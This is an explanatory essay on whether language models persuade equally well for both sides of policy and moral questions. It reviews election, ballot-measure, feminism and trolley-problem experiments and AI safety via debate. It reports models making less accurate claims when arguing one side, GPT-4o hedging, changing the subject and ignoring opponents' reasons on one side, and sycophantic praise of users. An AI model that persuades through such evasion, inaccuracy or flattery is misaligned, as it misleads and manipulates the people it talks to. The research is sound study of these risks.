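# Do language models persuade equally well for either side of a policy or moral question?

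## What would equal persuasion mean, and how is it tested?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to write from a very large body of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and a user can have the same chatbot argue for a higher minimum wage in one conversation and against it in the next. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, researchers have run dozens of experiments on whether such arguments change people's minds, and they often do. Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* and found that language models have frequently persuaded as well as humans, and sometimes better. A narrower question is whether a model moves people as far when it argues for a policy as when it argues against it.

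The direction of a model's persuasion is the side it argues for. Researchers in AI safety, who study how to keep AI systems doing what people want, have a particular reason to care about direction. As systems become more capable, people will have to judge answers they could not have worked out themselves. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two models argue in front of a human judge. Both models see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then picks the model that gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each model for winning, and one model's win is the other's loss. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, so the right answer tends to win.

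Irving and colleagues tested debate informally with a photograph of a cat or a dog. Two human debaters saw the picture, but the judge did not. One debater had to lie about the animal, and each could reveal a single pixel. The honest player usually won. Anyone can check who was right in that game by looking at the photograph, but there is no comparable way to check whether a country should raise its minimum wage or whether eating meat is wrong. Irving and colleagues conceded that a person could believe in debate for cats and dogs and still doubt it for complex moral questions, where the judge may start with a mistaken moral feeling and refuse to give it up.

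*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes the same difficulty for experimenters. Without an independent source of truth, they can't measure whether a debate produced the correct answer, so research has to begin with questions whose answers are known, and it gets harder as the questions depend more on values. Some questions may have no single answer. The paper allows that people would still disagree about good and bad even if they had as much knowledge and time to think as they wanted.

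Persuasion experiments partly get around the problem of not knowing which side is right, because an experimenter can still have a model argue each side and measure how far each case moves people. If the two cases move people equally far, a pessimist about debate will conclude that winning depends on skill in arguing and that the better-supported side has no built-in advantage. The better-supported side here means the one that evidence and reasons favour, by some standard independent of who wins. The pessimist's conclusion may not follow even if the two effects are equal, and equality is itself hard to define and even harder to demonstrate.

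### How a persuasion experiment works

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, and their procedure illustrates how the other studies work. A participant first rates agreement with a few statements of a political opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. The participant then chats with a language model instructed to persuade them of a stance that the researchers chose beforehand. The conversation must last at least two turns and can last up to ten; the average was seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards the participant rates the same statements again. A control group answers the questions without a persuasive conversation.

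The persuasion effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings at the end. If people who talked with the model finish at 59 on average and the control group finishes at 51, the effect is eight points, whatever either group said at the start. The first rating is still useful because it makes the estimate more precise and records who agreed and who disagreed before the conversation.

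Experiments include a control group because people's answers can change even when nobody tries to persuade them. People may read a question differently the second time, or see the news in between. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), an experiment on moral judgments, had its control group talk to a neutral chatbot. Their ratings drifted slightly down on the study's index right after the conversation and slightly up two weeks later. Other teams give the control group something irrelevant to fill the time. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) showed their placebo group a nonpolitical video.

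Some researchers use no control group of this kind and instead compare each participant's answer with their earlier one. This is fine for many purposes. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had all 1,500 participants talk with a persuasive chatbot and varied only what the screen disclosed about it. Any drift affects each group alike, so comparing the groups cancels it out.

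Opinion drift unrelated to the model distorts a comparison between directions because it adds to the measured effect on one side and subtracts from it on the other. Suppose a model moves people six points towards whichever side it argues, while something else moves everyone two points towards support. The before-and-after figures will show eight points for the case in favour and four for the case against. The model will appear to argue one side twice as well as the other, although the whole gap comes from drift. An experiment on direction therefore needs a control group even more than an ordinary persuasion experiment does.

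Noels and colleagues distinguish real shifts in belief, attitude or behaviour from stand-ins such as how convincing people say a message was. A test of equal persuasion should count only the shifts, because a participant can rate an argument highly without being persuaded by it.

### Equality in two directions

Call the control group's average final rating C. Call the average F among people who heard the case for the policy, and A among people who heard the case against. The effect of arguing for is F − C. The effect of arguing against is C − A, with the subtraction turned round so that a positive number always means movement towards the model's side. Persuasion is direction-neutral when the two are equal:

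F − C = C − A

If a model persuades equally well for both sides, the control group's average is halfway between the averages of the other two groups. For example, if the control group averages 55 and the model brings one group to 63 and the other to 47, it has moved each by eight points. If the second group instead averages 51, the effects are eight and four points, a gap of four.

Two common ways of reporting results hide this gap. The first leaves out the control group and compares F with A directly, which gives the sum of the two effects (twelve points in the last example) but not the size of each. The second averages over directions. The moral-judgment experiment just mentioned uses an index that scores any movement towards the chatbot's goal as positive, whichever direction that is. This index is a sensible measure of whether the chatbot persuades at all, but its average is six both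 when each direction has an effect of six and when one has an effect of twelve and the other has none.

Direction-neutral persuasion is also a weak requirement. A model meets it if it moves nobody either way, or if it moves people twenty points towards whichever side its owner wants. The requirement concerns people who hear one side at a time, whereas a judge in a debate hears both.

### What a clean comparison needs

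A gap between F − C and C − A can come from the issue, the audience or the model. To isolate the effect of the issue, an experimenter has to hold the audience and model constant. This requires using the same model for both sides, randomly assigning participants to a side, and choosing participants whose initial views could shift in either direction.

The test has to use the same model for both sides because models differ in how persuasive they are. In their second study, Chen and colleagues tested four models on the same two policies. The most persuasive, Claude Sonnet 4.5, won over about 19 people in a hundred, against 12 for Grok 4. If one side had used Claude and the other Grok, a gap of seven points would have appeared that had nothing to do with the merits of either case. Instructions matter as much. GPT-5 had an effect of about 20 points when told simply to persuade and about 11 when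 told to rely on facts and evidence. So the wording of the prompt also has to match across directions, as does everything participants see around the chat. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, an identical chatbot lost about half its effect when people saw a card on the screen explaining what it was trying to do. If a model's purpose were more obvious on one side than on the other, that alone might produce a gap.

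The model also has to follow instructions to argue either side. Chen and colleagues checked this and, in their second study, found one conversation in which Claude declined to persuade the participant and set out both sides instead. One refusal among thousands of conversations doesn't affect the results. If refusals were concentrated on one side of an issue, though, the average effect for that side would shrink, and the experiment would be measuring the model's willingness to argue as well as its persuasiveness. A harder problem is that a model that always complies may still write a better case for the side it would favour if it weren't assigned one. Using the same model on both sides therefore doesn't guarantee equally good arguments.

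A test of equal persuasion should randomly assign which side the model argues to each participant, regardless of what that participant already believes. In an experiment that Lin and colleagues ran around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, participants talked with a model that was randomly assigned to advocate one of the top two candidates, according to the abstract Rand (2025) circulated in *AI political persuasion papers in Nature+Science*. With enough participants, the groups hearing the case for each candidate are similar in age, party, stubbornness and everything else, so differences between the groups cannot explain a difference in the effects.

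Dropout can undo the balance created by randomly assigning which side the chatbot argues. Participants may quit when it argues against a belief they hold strongly, and if more quit on one side, the remaining groups are no longer comparable. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 1.7 and 3.5 per cent of participants after assigning them to a condition, with some evidence that the losses differed between conditions. Their main results held when they reran the analyses, counting everyone who left as not having changed their mind.

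A test also has to randomly assign people to both directions of the same issue, which even large experiments may not do. Hackenburg and colleagues balanced liberal and conservative stances across their 707 issues. But for part of the list they had a model write four stances on each sub-topic, two leaning each way, without requiring the conservative stances to be the opposites of the liberal ones. Comparing the two groups would therefore mix the effect of the side with the effect of the proposal. The first study by Chen and colleagues is a simpler example. Their chatbots argued for in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants and against a 15-dollar minimum wage, and never the reverse. The effects were about 20 and 14 points, but the six-point gap doesn't establish a liberal advantage because it could come from the difference between the two issues.

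In their second study, Chen and colleagues fixed this by having the chatbots argue both sides of both issues, but they gave up randomised direction. They first asked people for their view, allowing no neutral answers, and then had the chatbot argue the opposite side. This counter-attitudinal assignment ensures that every conversation is with someone the model might move, but it also means that the two directions are tested on different people. Everyone who heard the case for the minimum wage had started out against it, and vice versa. When the effects proved larger in favour of the policies, Chen and colleagues said they could not tell why. The models might argue the Democratic side better, or people on the conservative side might be easier to move. Prolific, the online platform used to recruit participants, might attract an unusual selection of people, or the two issues might be unusual.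 With this design, recruiting more people would not separate these explanations.

The condition experimenters most easily overlook is that ratings need room to move in both directions. On a scale of 0 to 100, a participant who rates a policy at 95 can go up by only five points but down by 95. When many people start near the top, the case in favour will look weak because their ratings have little room to rise. Researchers call this a ceiling effect, and the same problem at the bottom of the scale a floor effect. To avoid both, Hackenburg and colleagues chose ten stances with moderate public support for their first set of conversations.

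The starting split of opinion matters even when nobody is near the end of the scale, because people who disagree with a stance tend to move further than people who already accept it. In the average condition that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, the effect was 9.4 points overall and 15.2 points among those who had disagreed. Suppose that 80 per cent of people support a policy, and that people move 15 points if they disagree with the model's side and five if they agree with it. Only a fifth of the audience disagrees with the case for the policy, so its average effect is 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 5, or seven points. Four fifths disagree with the case against, so its average effect is 13 points. Under randomised direction, the experimenter reports a gap of six points. Under counter-attitudinal assignment, with the same people and the same model, both effects are 15 points and the gap is zero.

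Both reports would be correct. A campaign that wants to know the effect of a chatbot talking to the whole electorate needs the seven and the thirteen. Someone who wants to know whether opponents and supporters are equally easy to persuade needs the two fifteens. Researchers who randomise direction and also record starting opinions can work out both, because their data include the participants who heard the side they disagreed with, so randomised direction seems the better default. It lets the reader see how much of a gap comes from the numbers of supporters and opponents, though the two groups may still differ in other ways.

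### Points and odds

A mathematical problem related to room to move arises even in a perfectly run experiment. Many researchers reduce opinions to yes or no and report percentages, so the same shift in opinion changes the percentage by different amounts depending on where people start.

Researchers usually describe a shift in opinion in terms of odds. If 80 people in a hundred support a policy and 20 do not, the odds of support are 80 to 20, or 4. The odds ratio compares two groups by dividing the odds in one by the odds in the other, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. Statisticians often use the logarithm of the odds because equal shifts up and down on that scale add up to zero.

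Suppose a model shifts the log-odds of support by 0.5, an odds ratio of about 1.65, for the policy with 80 per cent support. Arguing in favour multiplies the odds of 4 by 1.65, giving about 6.6, or 86.8 per cent support, a gain of 6.8 points. Arguing against divides the odds by 1.65, giving about 2.4, or 70.8 per cent support, a loss of 9.2 points. The case against appears to have done better by more than two points, even though the shift in log-odds was the same size in both directions.

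| Support at the start | Model argues for (log-odds +0.5) | Model argues against (log-odds −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +9.2 points | −6.8 points |
| 50% | +12.2 points | −12.2 points |
| 80% | +6.8 points | −9.2 points |
| 95% | +1.9 points | −3.0 points |

Equal shifts in percentage points can also produce unequal odds ratios. If a model moved support from 80 per cent up to 88 or down to 72, most people would call those 8-point shifts symmetrical, but the odds ratios are 1.83 for the case in favour and 1.56 for the case against. Non-zero effects can be equal on both scales only when support starts at exactly half.

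Whether two arguments are "equally persuasive" therefore depends on the scale, and neither percentage points nor log-odds is the one correct choice. Percentage points measure the net share of people who changed sides, which is what matters in an election or on a panel of judges. Log-odds come closer to measuring the strength of the persuasion, if we assume that persuasion acts on everyone's log-odds, which may be wrong. A cautious reader will look for results on both scales and give little weight to a gap that appears on only one. Proportional change, which the moral-judgment experiment used, gives different sizes to the same change in opposite directions. A rise from 20 to 30 is a 50% increase, while a fall from 30 to 20 is a 33% decrease.

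Turning ratings into yes or no also requires deciding how to count the undecided. On the immigration question in their first study, Chen and colleagues counted any support as 1 and both opposition and indifference as 0. Such a rule registers a change when a supporter becomes undecided but not when an opponent does. If it were used to compare persuasion in both directions, it would make the case against look more persuasive relative to the case for. Chen and colleagues also give results on the full five-point scale in an appendix, and those are better for comparing directions.

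### Why "no significant difference" is not equality

Suppose a well-run experiment measures persuasion in percentage points and finds an effect of six points for the case in favour and four points for the case against. Each figure has a standard error of 1.5 points, meaning that it would typically vary by about that much if the experiment were repeated with new people. Is persuasion equally strong for both sides?

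The gap is two points. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of the gap is the square root of 1.5² + 1.5², or about 2.1, which is larger than the standard error of either estimate. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true gaps reasonably compatible with the data, extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap, from about −2.2 to 6.2 points. Because this interval includes zero, a conventional test finds no significant difference, and a careless writer will report that the model persuaded equally well for both sides.

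The experiment was too small to tell whether the model persuades equally well for both sides. The same interval includes a true gap of six points, as large as the bigger of the two effects, and also a small advantage for the other side.

It may be even less informative than that, because the two estimates are independent only if each direction has its own control group, and most experimenters would use one control group for both. If that group scores a point too high, the case for the policy looks a point too weak and the case against looks a point too strong, so the gap is off by two points. With three groups of equal size and the same standard errors of 1.5, the standard error of the gap grows from 2.1 to 2.6 and the interval widens to about −3.1 to 7.1. An experimenter who cares about direction should put extra people in the control group.

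An equivalence test is the proper tool for claiming equality. An ordinary test starts from the assumption that there is no gap, and a small or noisy experiment tends to leave that assumption unrejected even when a gap exists. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the gap is large, so noisy data make it harder to conclude that the effects are equivalent. Before seeing any data, the researchers fix a margin, which is the largest gap they would be willing to ignore. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a gap as large as the margin in favour of the first side and one to rule out the same gap in favour of the second. They may call the effects equivalent only if both tests succeed. At the usual 5 per cent level, this amounts to checking whether the 90 per cent confidence interval for the gap fits entirely inside the margin.

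Rauchfleisch and Jungherr provide a recent example, though they studied disclosure rather than direction. They tested whether telling people that they are talking to an AI makes the chatbot less persuasive. Before collecting data, they set a margin of 3.7 points either way on the 0–100 scale. The estimated difference between participants with and without the label was 0.06 points, with a 90 per cent interval from −1.97 to 2.08. Because the whole interval falls well inside the margin, they could conclude that any effect of the label was small, which is a much stronger claim than not having found one.

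In the example with six points and four, the 90 per cent interval for the gap is about −1.5 to 5.5, assuming separate control groups, which is the more favourable case. The result would pass an equivalence test only with a margin above 5.5 points, which is too wide to be useful because it would treat effects of six points and half a point as equal. To have a four-in-five chance of confirming equality to within three points, even if the true gap is zero, the researchers would need a standard error of about 1.0, and that takes a little over four times as many participants.

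The choice of margin needs as much scrutiny as the result. A margin of 3.7 points was reasonable for Rauchfleisch and Jungherr because it was less than a third of the 12.6 points by which their chatbot shifted opinion in the group that saw no disclosure. In a study where each direction moves people by four or five points, one side could be nearly twice as persuasive as the other and still pass as equivalent under the same margin. A very large experiment can also find a gap that is both statistically significant and within the margin, such as half a point with a very small standard error, which is real but too small to matter much.

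Persuasion can look equal on average across many issues even when there are large gaps on individual ones. If the case in favour is five points stronger on the minimum wage and the case against is five points stronger on immigration, the average gap is zero, but persuasion is not direction-neutral on either issue. Testing each issue separately would reveal these gaps, but it requires a great many participants. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr examined their 60 policies individually, but with 1,500 participants they had only 25 per policy, so they had to use a method that pulls each policy's estimate towards the average across all policies. This makes the estimates more stable, but it also shrinks any real differences between issues, which a study of direction is meant to find.

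## Do both sides gain equally in elections and ballot measures?

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had language models campaign in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and a 2024 Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs. They randomly assigned which side the model argued for in the three election experiments, but in Massachusetts they did so only for people without a strong view, which makes those results harder to interpret.

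### How the election experiments worked

In the American experiment, 2,306 people rated their preference on a scale from 0 (strongly Harris) to 100 (strongly Trump). Some then picked the policy issue that mattered most to their vote, and the rest picked a personal quality such as integrity. They all wrote a few sentences about their choice. The model received each person's answers and rating, then exchanged three rounds of messages with them over about eight minutes. Participants then rated the candidates again. The prompts for the two candidates had the same wording with the names swapped, and dropout rates were about the same for both sides.

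The models in the American experiment were also meant to encourage their own candidate's supporters to vote and discourage the other side's. A Harris supporter assigned to the Trump model therefore heard reasons both to prefer Trump and to stay at home. Two of the referees, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, objected to this mixed message in the peer review file of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025). Lin and colleagues dropped the discouragement in Canada and Poland.

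It is not entirely clear what participants expected. Lin and colleagues told them beforehand that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, but according to a Nature Asia press summary (2025), participants knew it would try to persuade them.

No one in the election experiments talked to a neutral chatbot, so the effect of persuasion in each direction is the change from a person's first rating to their second. Changes in ratings that would have happened without persuasion could therefore skew the comparison between the two sides.

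### Three elections

The Canadian and Polish data give the clearest comparison, because Lin and colleagues report the shift towards each candidate separately. In Canada, 1,530 people talked with a model arguing for Mark Carney of the Liberal Party or Pierre Poilievre of the Conservative Party. In Poland, 2,118 people talked with a model arguing for Rafał Trzaskowski, the mayor of Warsaw, or Karol Nawrocki, the more right-leaning candidate. Some participants got a model with altered instructions. The model with standard instructions moved people about five points towards whichever candidate it backed. The brackets in the table show 95 per cent confidence intervals.

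| Election | Measure | Model argues for | Model argues for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Preference, 0–100 scale | Carney: 4.55 (2.71 to 6.39) | Poilievre: 5.15 (3.35 to 6.95) |
| Poland | Preference, 0–100 scale | Trzaskowski: 5.24 (2.70 to 7.79) | Nawrocki: 5.17 (2.89 to 7.45) |
| United States | Share choosing the candidate, in percentage points | Harris: 2.13 (1.21 to 3.05) | Trump: 1.41 (0.57 to 2.26) |

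Lin and colleagues didn't test whether the effects in the two directions differed, but their intervals allow a rough check. The Canadian gap is 0.6 points in Poilievre's favour, with a 95 per cent interval from about −2.0 to 3.2. The Polish gap is 0.1 points, with an interval from about −3.4 to 3.5. An equivalence test would pass in both countries with a margin of three points and fail in both with a margin of two. Three points is a generous margin for effects of only about five points. The two estimates in each country are very close, but the experiments were too small to show that the true effects are equally close.

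The American figures are smaller and harder to divide between the two sides. On the preference scale, people who had talked with the Trump model finished 2.9 points closer to Trump than people who had talked with the Harris model. That is the sum of the two effects, so each would be about 1.4 points if they were equal. In press accounts, the Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, but the accounts differ on whether the Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points or "more than two". The study's supplement doesn't contain this breakdown, and its figures just above two for the Trump model are for vote choice and turnout.

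The supplement does report results by direction for a separate question, which asked whom people would vote for if the election were held that day. The Harris model's gain was about 50% larger than the Trump model's, but the gap was only 0.7 percentage points, with an interval from about −0.5 to 2.0. Neither model's effect differed detectably between the two candidates' supporters.

The regression for the preference scale also hints at a gap. The Harris and Trump models left their audiences further apart among people who initially leaned towards Trump. The distance grew by 0.8 points (interval 0.04 to 1.5) for each standard deviation of starting preference, a measure of how spread out the first ratings were. The Harris model may have been better at winning over Trump supporters than the Trump model was at winning over Harris supporters, or the Trump model may have strengthened its own supporters'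 preference. We can't distinguish between these explanations from this result.

In all three countries, the models shifted preferences more among the other candidate's supporters than among their own candidate's supporters. According to the replies to the referees, vote share rose by roughly ten percentage points in Canada and Poland among people who had not initially backed the model's candidate. People already in favour had less room to shift their preferences, but in the United States their stated chance of voting rose by similar amounts on both sides, 2.4 points for Harris supporters after talking with the Harris model and 2.6 for Trump supporters after talking with the Trump model. The attempts to discourage opponents from voting had no detectable effect in either direction.

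Lin and colleagues contacted the American participants again more than a month later, and 84 per cent responded. They estimated how much of the effect had lasted from how well each person's immediate change in preference predicted the change still present at follow-up, and concluded that about a third remained. If everyone who didn't respond had gone back to their original view, the figure would be a quarter. Comparing the two groups at follow-up gives a similar estimate, 26 per cent of the original effect, but it is too noisy to rule out zero.

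The study doesn't report how long the effect lasted in each direction. At follow-up, people who had talked with the Harris model were still 3.0 percentage points more likely to choose Harris than people who had talked with the Trump model, while the corresponding difference for choosing Trump was almost exactly zero. Both figures compare the same two groups and would have been identical if everyone had chosen Harris or Trump. They differ because some people chose a third candidate or no one, so they don't show that only the Harris model had a lasting effect.

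### A policy on the ballot

That problem is one of several reasons a choice between candidates is a poor stand-in for a policy question. A model can move someone along a scale from Harris to Trump by praising one candidate or attacking the other. Nai and Vargiu also pointed out that a rating of 50 might mean equal support, equal dislike or no interest in either. Participants chose the topic, so one person might have heard the case for Harris on abortion and another the case for Trump on immigration. Voters had also already heard a great deal about Trump in particular, which Lin and colleagues suggest may be why the American effects were so small.

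A ballot measure at least gives both models the same proposal to argue about. Massachusetts voters had to decide on Question 4, which would have legalised and regulated certain psychedelic substances. Lin and colleagues divided 501 people by how strongly they supported it on a scale from 0 to 100:

- The 193 people between 20 and 80 heard the case for voting yes or the case for voting no, at random.
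- The 99 strong opponents, below 20, heard the case for yes or talked with a control chatbot, which argued that cats are better than dogs.
- The 209 strong supporters, above 80, heard the case for no or talked with the same control chatbot.

The experiment therefore used randomised direction in the middle and counter-attitudinal assignment at the ends.

Compared with the control group, the model moved strong opponents 14.8 points towards yes (interval 6.0 to 23.7) but strong supporters only 5.6 points towards no (2.3 to 8.9). The gap of 9.3 points is borderline statistically significant (about 0 to 18.6). On a closely related question, about attitudes to legalising psychedelics in general, the gap is 12 points (about 3 to 21). Ceiling and floor effects are unlikely to explain these gaps, because both groups started near their own end of the scale and had room to move most of the way across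 it.

The two cases seem to have been about equally persuasive in the middle group, which suggests that the case for yes was not simply better. People in that group who heard the case for yes finished 22.7 points above people who heard the case for no. This gap is again the sum of two effects, but the regression in the supplement by Lin and colleagues gives some idea of how it divides. It implies that someone who began at exactly 50 would end at about 62 after hearing the case for yes and about 39 after hearing the case for no, which are shifts of about 12 and 11 points.

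Persuasion looks nearly even when the side was assigned at random, but uneven when committed opponents are compared with committed supporters. This suggests that the difference comes more from the audience than from the issue. Strong supporters of psychedelics may know more about them or have tried them, and so be harder to persuade. But the evidence is thin, because the middle group had no control chatbot and fewer than a hundred people on each side. The study could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either side.

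### Did inaccurate claims make up the difference?

The models were instructed to be fact-based in the elections, but they were not equally accurate for every candidate. Lin and colleagues had a web-searching AI system from Perplexity rate the models' statements from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). To check this rater, they compared its ratings of 207 web articles with the average rating of three professional fact-checkers and found a correlation of 0.79. They also asked 801 Americans, split almost evenly between Democrats and Republicans, to consider 80 of its verdicts on the models' statements. On average, the participants leaned towards agreeing with every verdict.

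Models arguing for the right-leaning candidate scored lower on accuracy in all three countries. The gap was 22.5 points in the United States, but with the standard instructions it was only about two points in Canada and six in Poland. Lin and colleagues also gave twelve other models the opening messages of 400 participants, and those models' replies were also less accurate on average when they argued for Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary that Nature Asia quotes, warn that AI persuasion can "exploit imbalances in what the models 'know'".

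The ratings have a weakness that the checks don't remove. Some published examples lost marks for being one-sided as well as for being wrong. A passage defending Trump's education policy scored 20 partly because it left out the drawbacks, and one praising Harris's honesty scored 0 partly because it was subjective and biased. An advocate is bound to be one-sided, so the scores probably overstate how much either model got wrong. They may also distort the gap if the rater treated one side's opinions more leniently.

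Even if the accuracy scores are right, differences in accuracy poorly explain which side persuaded more. If false claims gave a side an edge, the Trump model should have had the largest advantage, but it did slightly worse than the Harris model. In Massachusetts, where the persuasion gap was largest, the accuracy of the yes and no models differed by about one point, which is well within the noise. Lin and colleagues also found no association between a conversation's accuracy and its persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues found that methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate, but they were comparing methods, not sides.

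Claims presented as facts did matter. When Lin and colleagues told the models to avoid them, the effect fell to 2.0 points for Carney and 2.5 for Poilievre, and to 1.9 for Trzaskowski and 0.4 for Nawrocki. Under this instruction, the pro-Nawrocki model even moved Nawrocki's own supporters 3.3 points towards Trzaskowski. One referee objected that the instruction was extreme because it also banned rationality, counterevidence and critical thinking, so the smaller effects may reflect more than the loss of facts.

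We can't tell from these comparisons how much false claims contributed to persuasion, because the models' accuracy depended on which side they argued and how the conversation went. The similar gains for Harris and Trump could even hide a difference between the two cases. If the Trump model had fewer persuasive facts available, it may have matched the Harris model only by making false claims.

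## What happens when models argue opposite sides of a moral question?

Two people could agree on every statistic about pay, childcare and violence against women and still disagree on the moral question of whether feminism has gone too far. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had a language model take each side of that question in spoken conversations. The question is partly political, but the experiment randomised which side the model took and included a control group. None of the election or ballot experiments did both.

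### Which way people moved on feminism

Frantzi and colleagues recruited 616 adults in the United Kingdom, with quotas for sex and political affiliation. Participants first rated how far feminism had gone, from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far). The average was 4.7, so neither side faced a much more hostile audience. Three groups then talked aloud for about ten minutes with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. In one group the model argued that feminism had not gone far enough, in another it argued that feminism had gone too far, and in the third it was given the topic but no stance. A control group instead recorded a short clip of their own views. Everyone then answered the rating question again.

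| Condition | People | Average change | Effect compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (recorded own views) | 164 | −0.22 | – |
| Model held "not far enough" | 151 | −1.13 | −0.96 (−1.29 to −0.64) |
| Model had no stance | 164 | −0.54 | −0.37 (−0.66 to −0.09) |
| Model held "too far" | 137 | +0.18 | +0.38 (0.14 to 0.62) |

Negative numbers are shifts towards "not far enough", and the brackets show 95 per cent confidence intervals. The effects in the last column are for someone who started at the midpoint of the scale.

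Both models moved people towards the side they argued, but the pro-feminist model moved them about two and a half times as far. The control group drifted slightly towards "not far enough". Without accounting for that drift, the pro-feminist model would have looked six times as persuasive as the opposing model.

Frantzi and colleagues compared each condition with the control group but didn't test the two stances against each other. A rough check using their figures gives a difference of 0.58 points between the two effects, with an interval from about 0.1 to 1.0 after accounting for the shared control group. The difference is probably real, but it could be small.

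Almost all of the gap comes from people who disagreed with the model. According to the regression, someone who started at 8 and heard the pro-feminist model would move about 1.7 points towards it, while someone who started at 2 and heard the "too far" model would move only about 0.6. People who already agreed with either model moved about 0.2. An experiment that assigned the same people only to models they disagreed with would therefore have found an even larger gap.

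Dropout probably doesn't explain the result. About 29 per cent of the people who passed the first attention check never reached the final analysis, and the "too far" group ended up the smallest. A test for uneven dropout fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). But only about a fifth of those who left had talked with the model, so few could have quit because of what it argued.

The condition without a stance suggests another way to read the results. Any conversation with GPT-4o about feminism may have moved people about a third of a point in the pro-feminist direction, with the assigned stance adding or subtracting about two thirds. That would produce almost exactly the three effects in the table. If so, steering the model worked about equally well both ways, and the gap comes from something all the conversations shared. The experiment is too small to confirm this. Compared with the model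 that had no stance, the effect of steering could have been larger for "too far" by about 0.7 points or larger for "not far enough" by about 0.4.

The common element could be GPT-4o's own leaning, the side it tends to take when nobody tells it which to argue. Frantzi and colleagues favour this explanation, and other researchers have also found political leanings in language models. But the control group spoke only briefly, while the others spent ten minutes on the subject. Thinking about feminism for that long may make people more sympathetic to it, whoever they talk to, or more reluctant to say it has gone too far.

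### How the model argued each side

Frantzi and colleagues looked for differences between the two cases by having Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read all 452 conversations. Gemini recorded whether GPT-4o had used each of six techniques: praising the user's point, introducing new evidence, asking leading questions, hedging, changing the subject to avoid an argument, and reframing what the user had said. It also judged whether GPT-4o had addressed the reasons users first gave for their view.

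GPT-4o introduced evidence in 98 per cent of conversations when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough and in 88 per cent when it argued that feminism had gone too far. The differences in evasion were larger. When arguing that feminism had gone too far, GPT-4o hedged in 89 per cent of conversations and changed the subject in 55 per cent. In the other two conditions, it hedged in at most 66 per cent and changed the subject in at most 27 per cent.

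The model also addressed the original reasons of 83 per cent of the people who disagreed with it when it argued the pro-feminist side, but only 24 per cent when it argued the "too far" side. On the "too far" side, it addressed the reasons of 92 per cent of those who agreed. This fits the finding that the "too far" model did poorly at persuading its opponents. It doesn't prove that evasion was the cause, because the techniques were not randomly assigned and the pro-feminist participants may have given reasons that were harder to answer.

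Frantzi and colleagues also describe the pro-feminist case as more coherent. In those conversations, praise, evidence and recasting tended to occur together, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.66, while the links were weak or absent in the "too far" conversations. But GPT-4o used both evidence and recasting in all but about three of the 151 pro-feminist conversations, so the correlations there depend on those few and are weaker evidence than they appear.

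The coding also has weaknesses. In a test set of 19 transcripts, Gemini agreed with a human coder on 92 per cent of judgments overall, but it caught only one of the three conversations in which the human found that GPT-4o had changed the subject to avoid an argument. The two agreed on whether a transcript contained evidence 84 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance because nearly every transcript contained some. The transcripts also revealed which side GPT-4o was on, so any bias in Gemini might have affected what it counted as evidence or evasion. These weaknesses cast more doubt on the ten-point difference in evidence than on the very large difference in how GPT-4o treated its opponents.

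People seem not to have noticed the difference in quality. Their opinions moved by different amounts between the conditions, but their ratings of how persuasive the conversation was didn't detectably differ. Gemini classed most of the conversations as sycophantic, meaning that GPT-4o praised users and softened its points so much that it left their position unchallenged. People in those conversations felt that the model agreed with them more and rated it as more persuasive, but sycophancy had no detectable association with how far their opinions moved.

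The instructions make the comparison harder to interpret. Frantzi and colleagues told the model which position it supported and asked it to "maintain your stance, if tenable". They did not tell it to persuade anyone, because they wanted to imitate an everyday chatbot that happens to express an opinion. The wording was the same for both sides, but "if tenable" let the model concede if its position seemed too weak to defend. If GPT-4o treated "too far" as the less tenable position, it was following its instructions when it hedged and changed the subject.

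The gap therefore reflects both how persuasive each case is and how readily the model makes it. That makes it the right measure for studying how opinionated chatbots affect public opinion, but a less informative one for AI debate, where conceding would serve no purpose. Instructing the model to persuade as strongly as possible might have shrunk the gap. It might also have had no effect, because, as Frantzi and colleagues acknowledge, there may be fewer widely accepted arguments that feminism has gone too far.

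### Judgments about particular acts

People who say that feminism has gone too far may be thinking of different things, but a question about a single act is narrower. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) used such a question in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they asked it whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its answer changed with the wording of the question. They kept three answers in favour and three against, and showed each participant one of the six.

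Participants then judged one of two versions of the trolley problem. In the switch version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the bridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the stranger.

In both dilemmas, people who had read an argument for the sacrifice were more likely to approve of it than people who had read an argument against it. This was true whether Krügel and colleagues attributed the text to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral advisor. In the bridge dilemma, the advice reversed the majority's verdict.

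Every participant received advice, so the difference between the groups is again the sum of the two effects. The reversal in the bridge dilemma gives a clue to their relative sizes. If most participants would have opposed pushing the stranger without advice, as people usually do, then the advice in favour must have persuaded many of them, while fewer people remained for the advice against to persuade. But this inference relies on a baseline from other studies.

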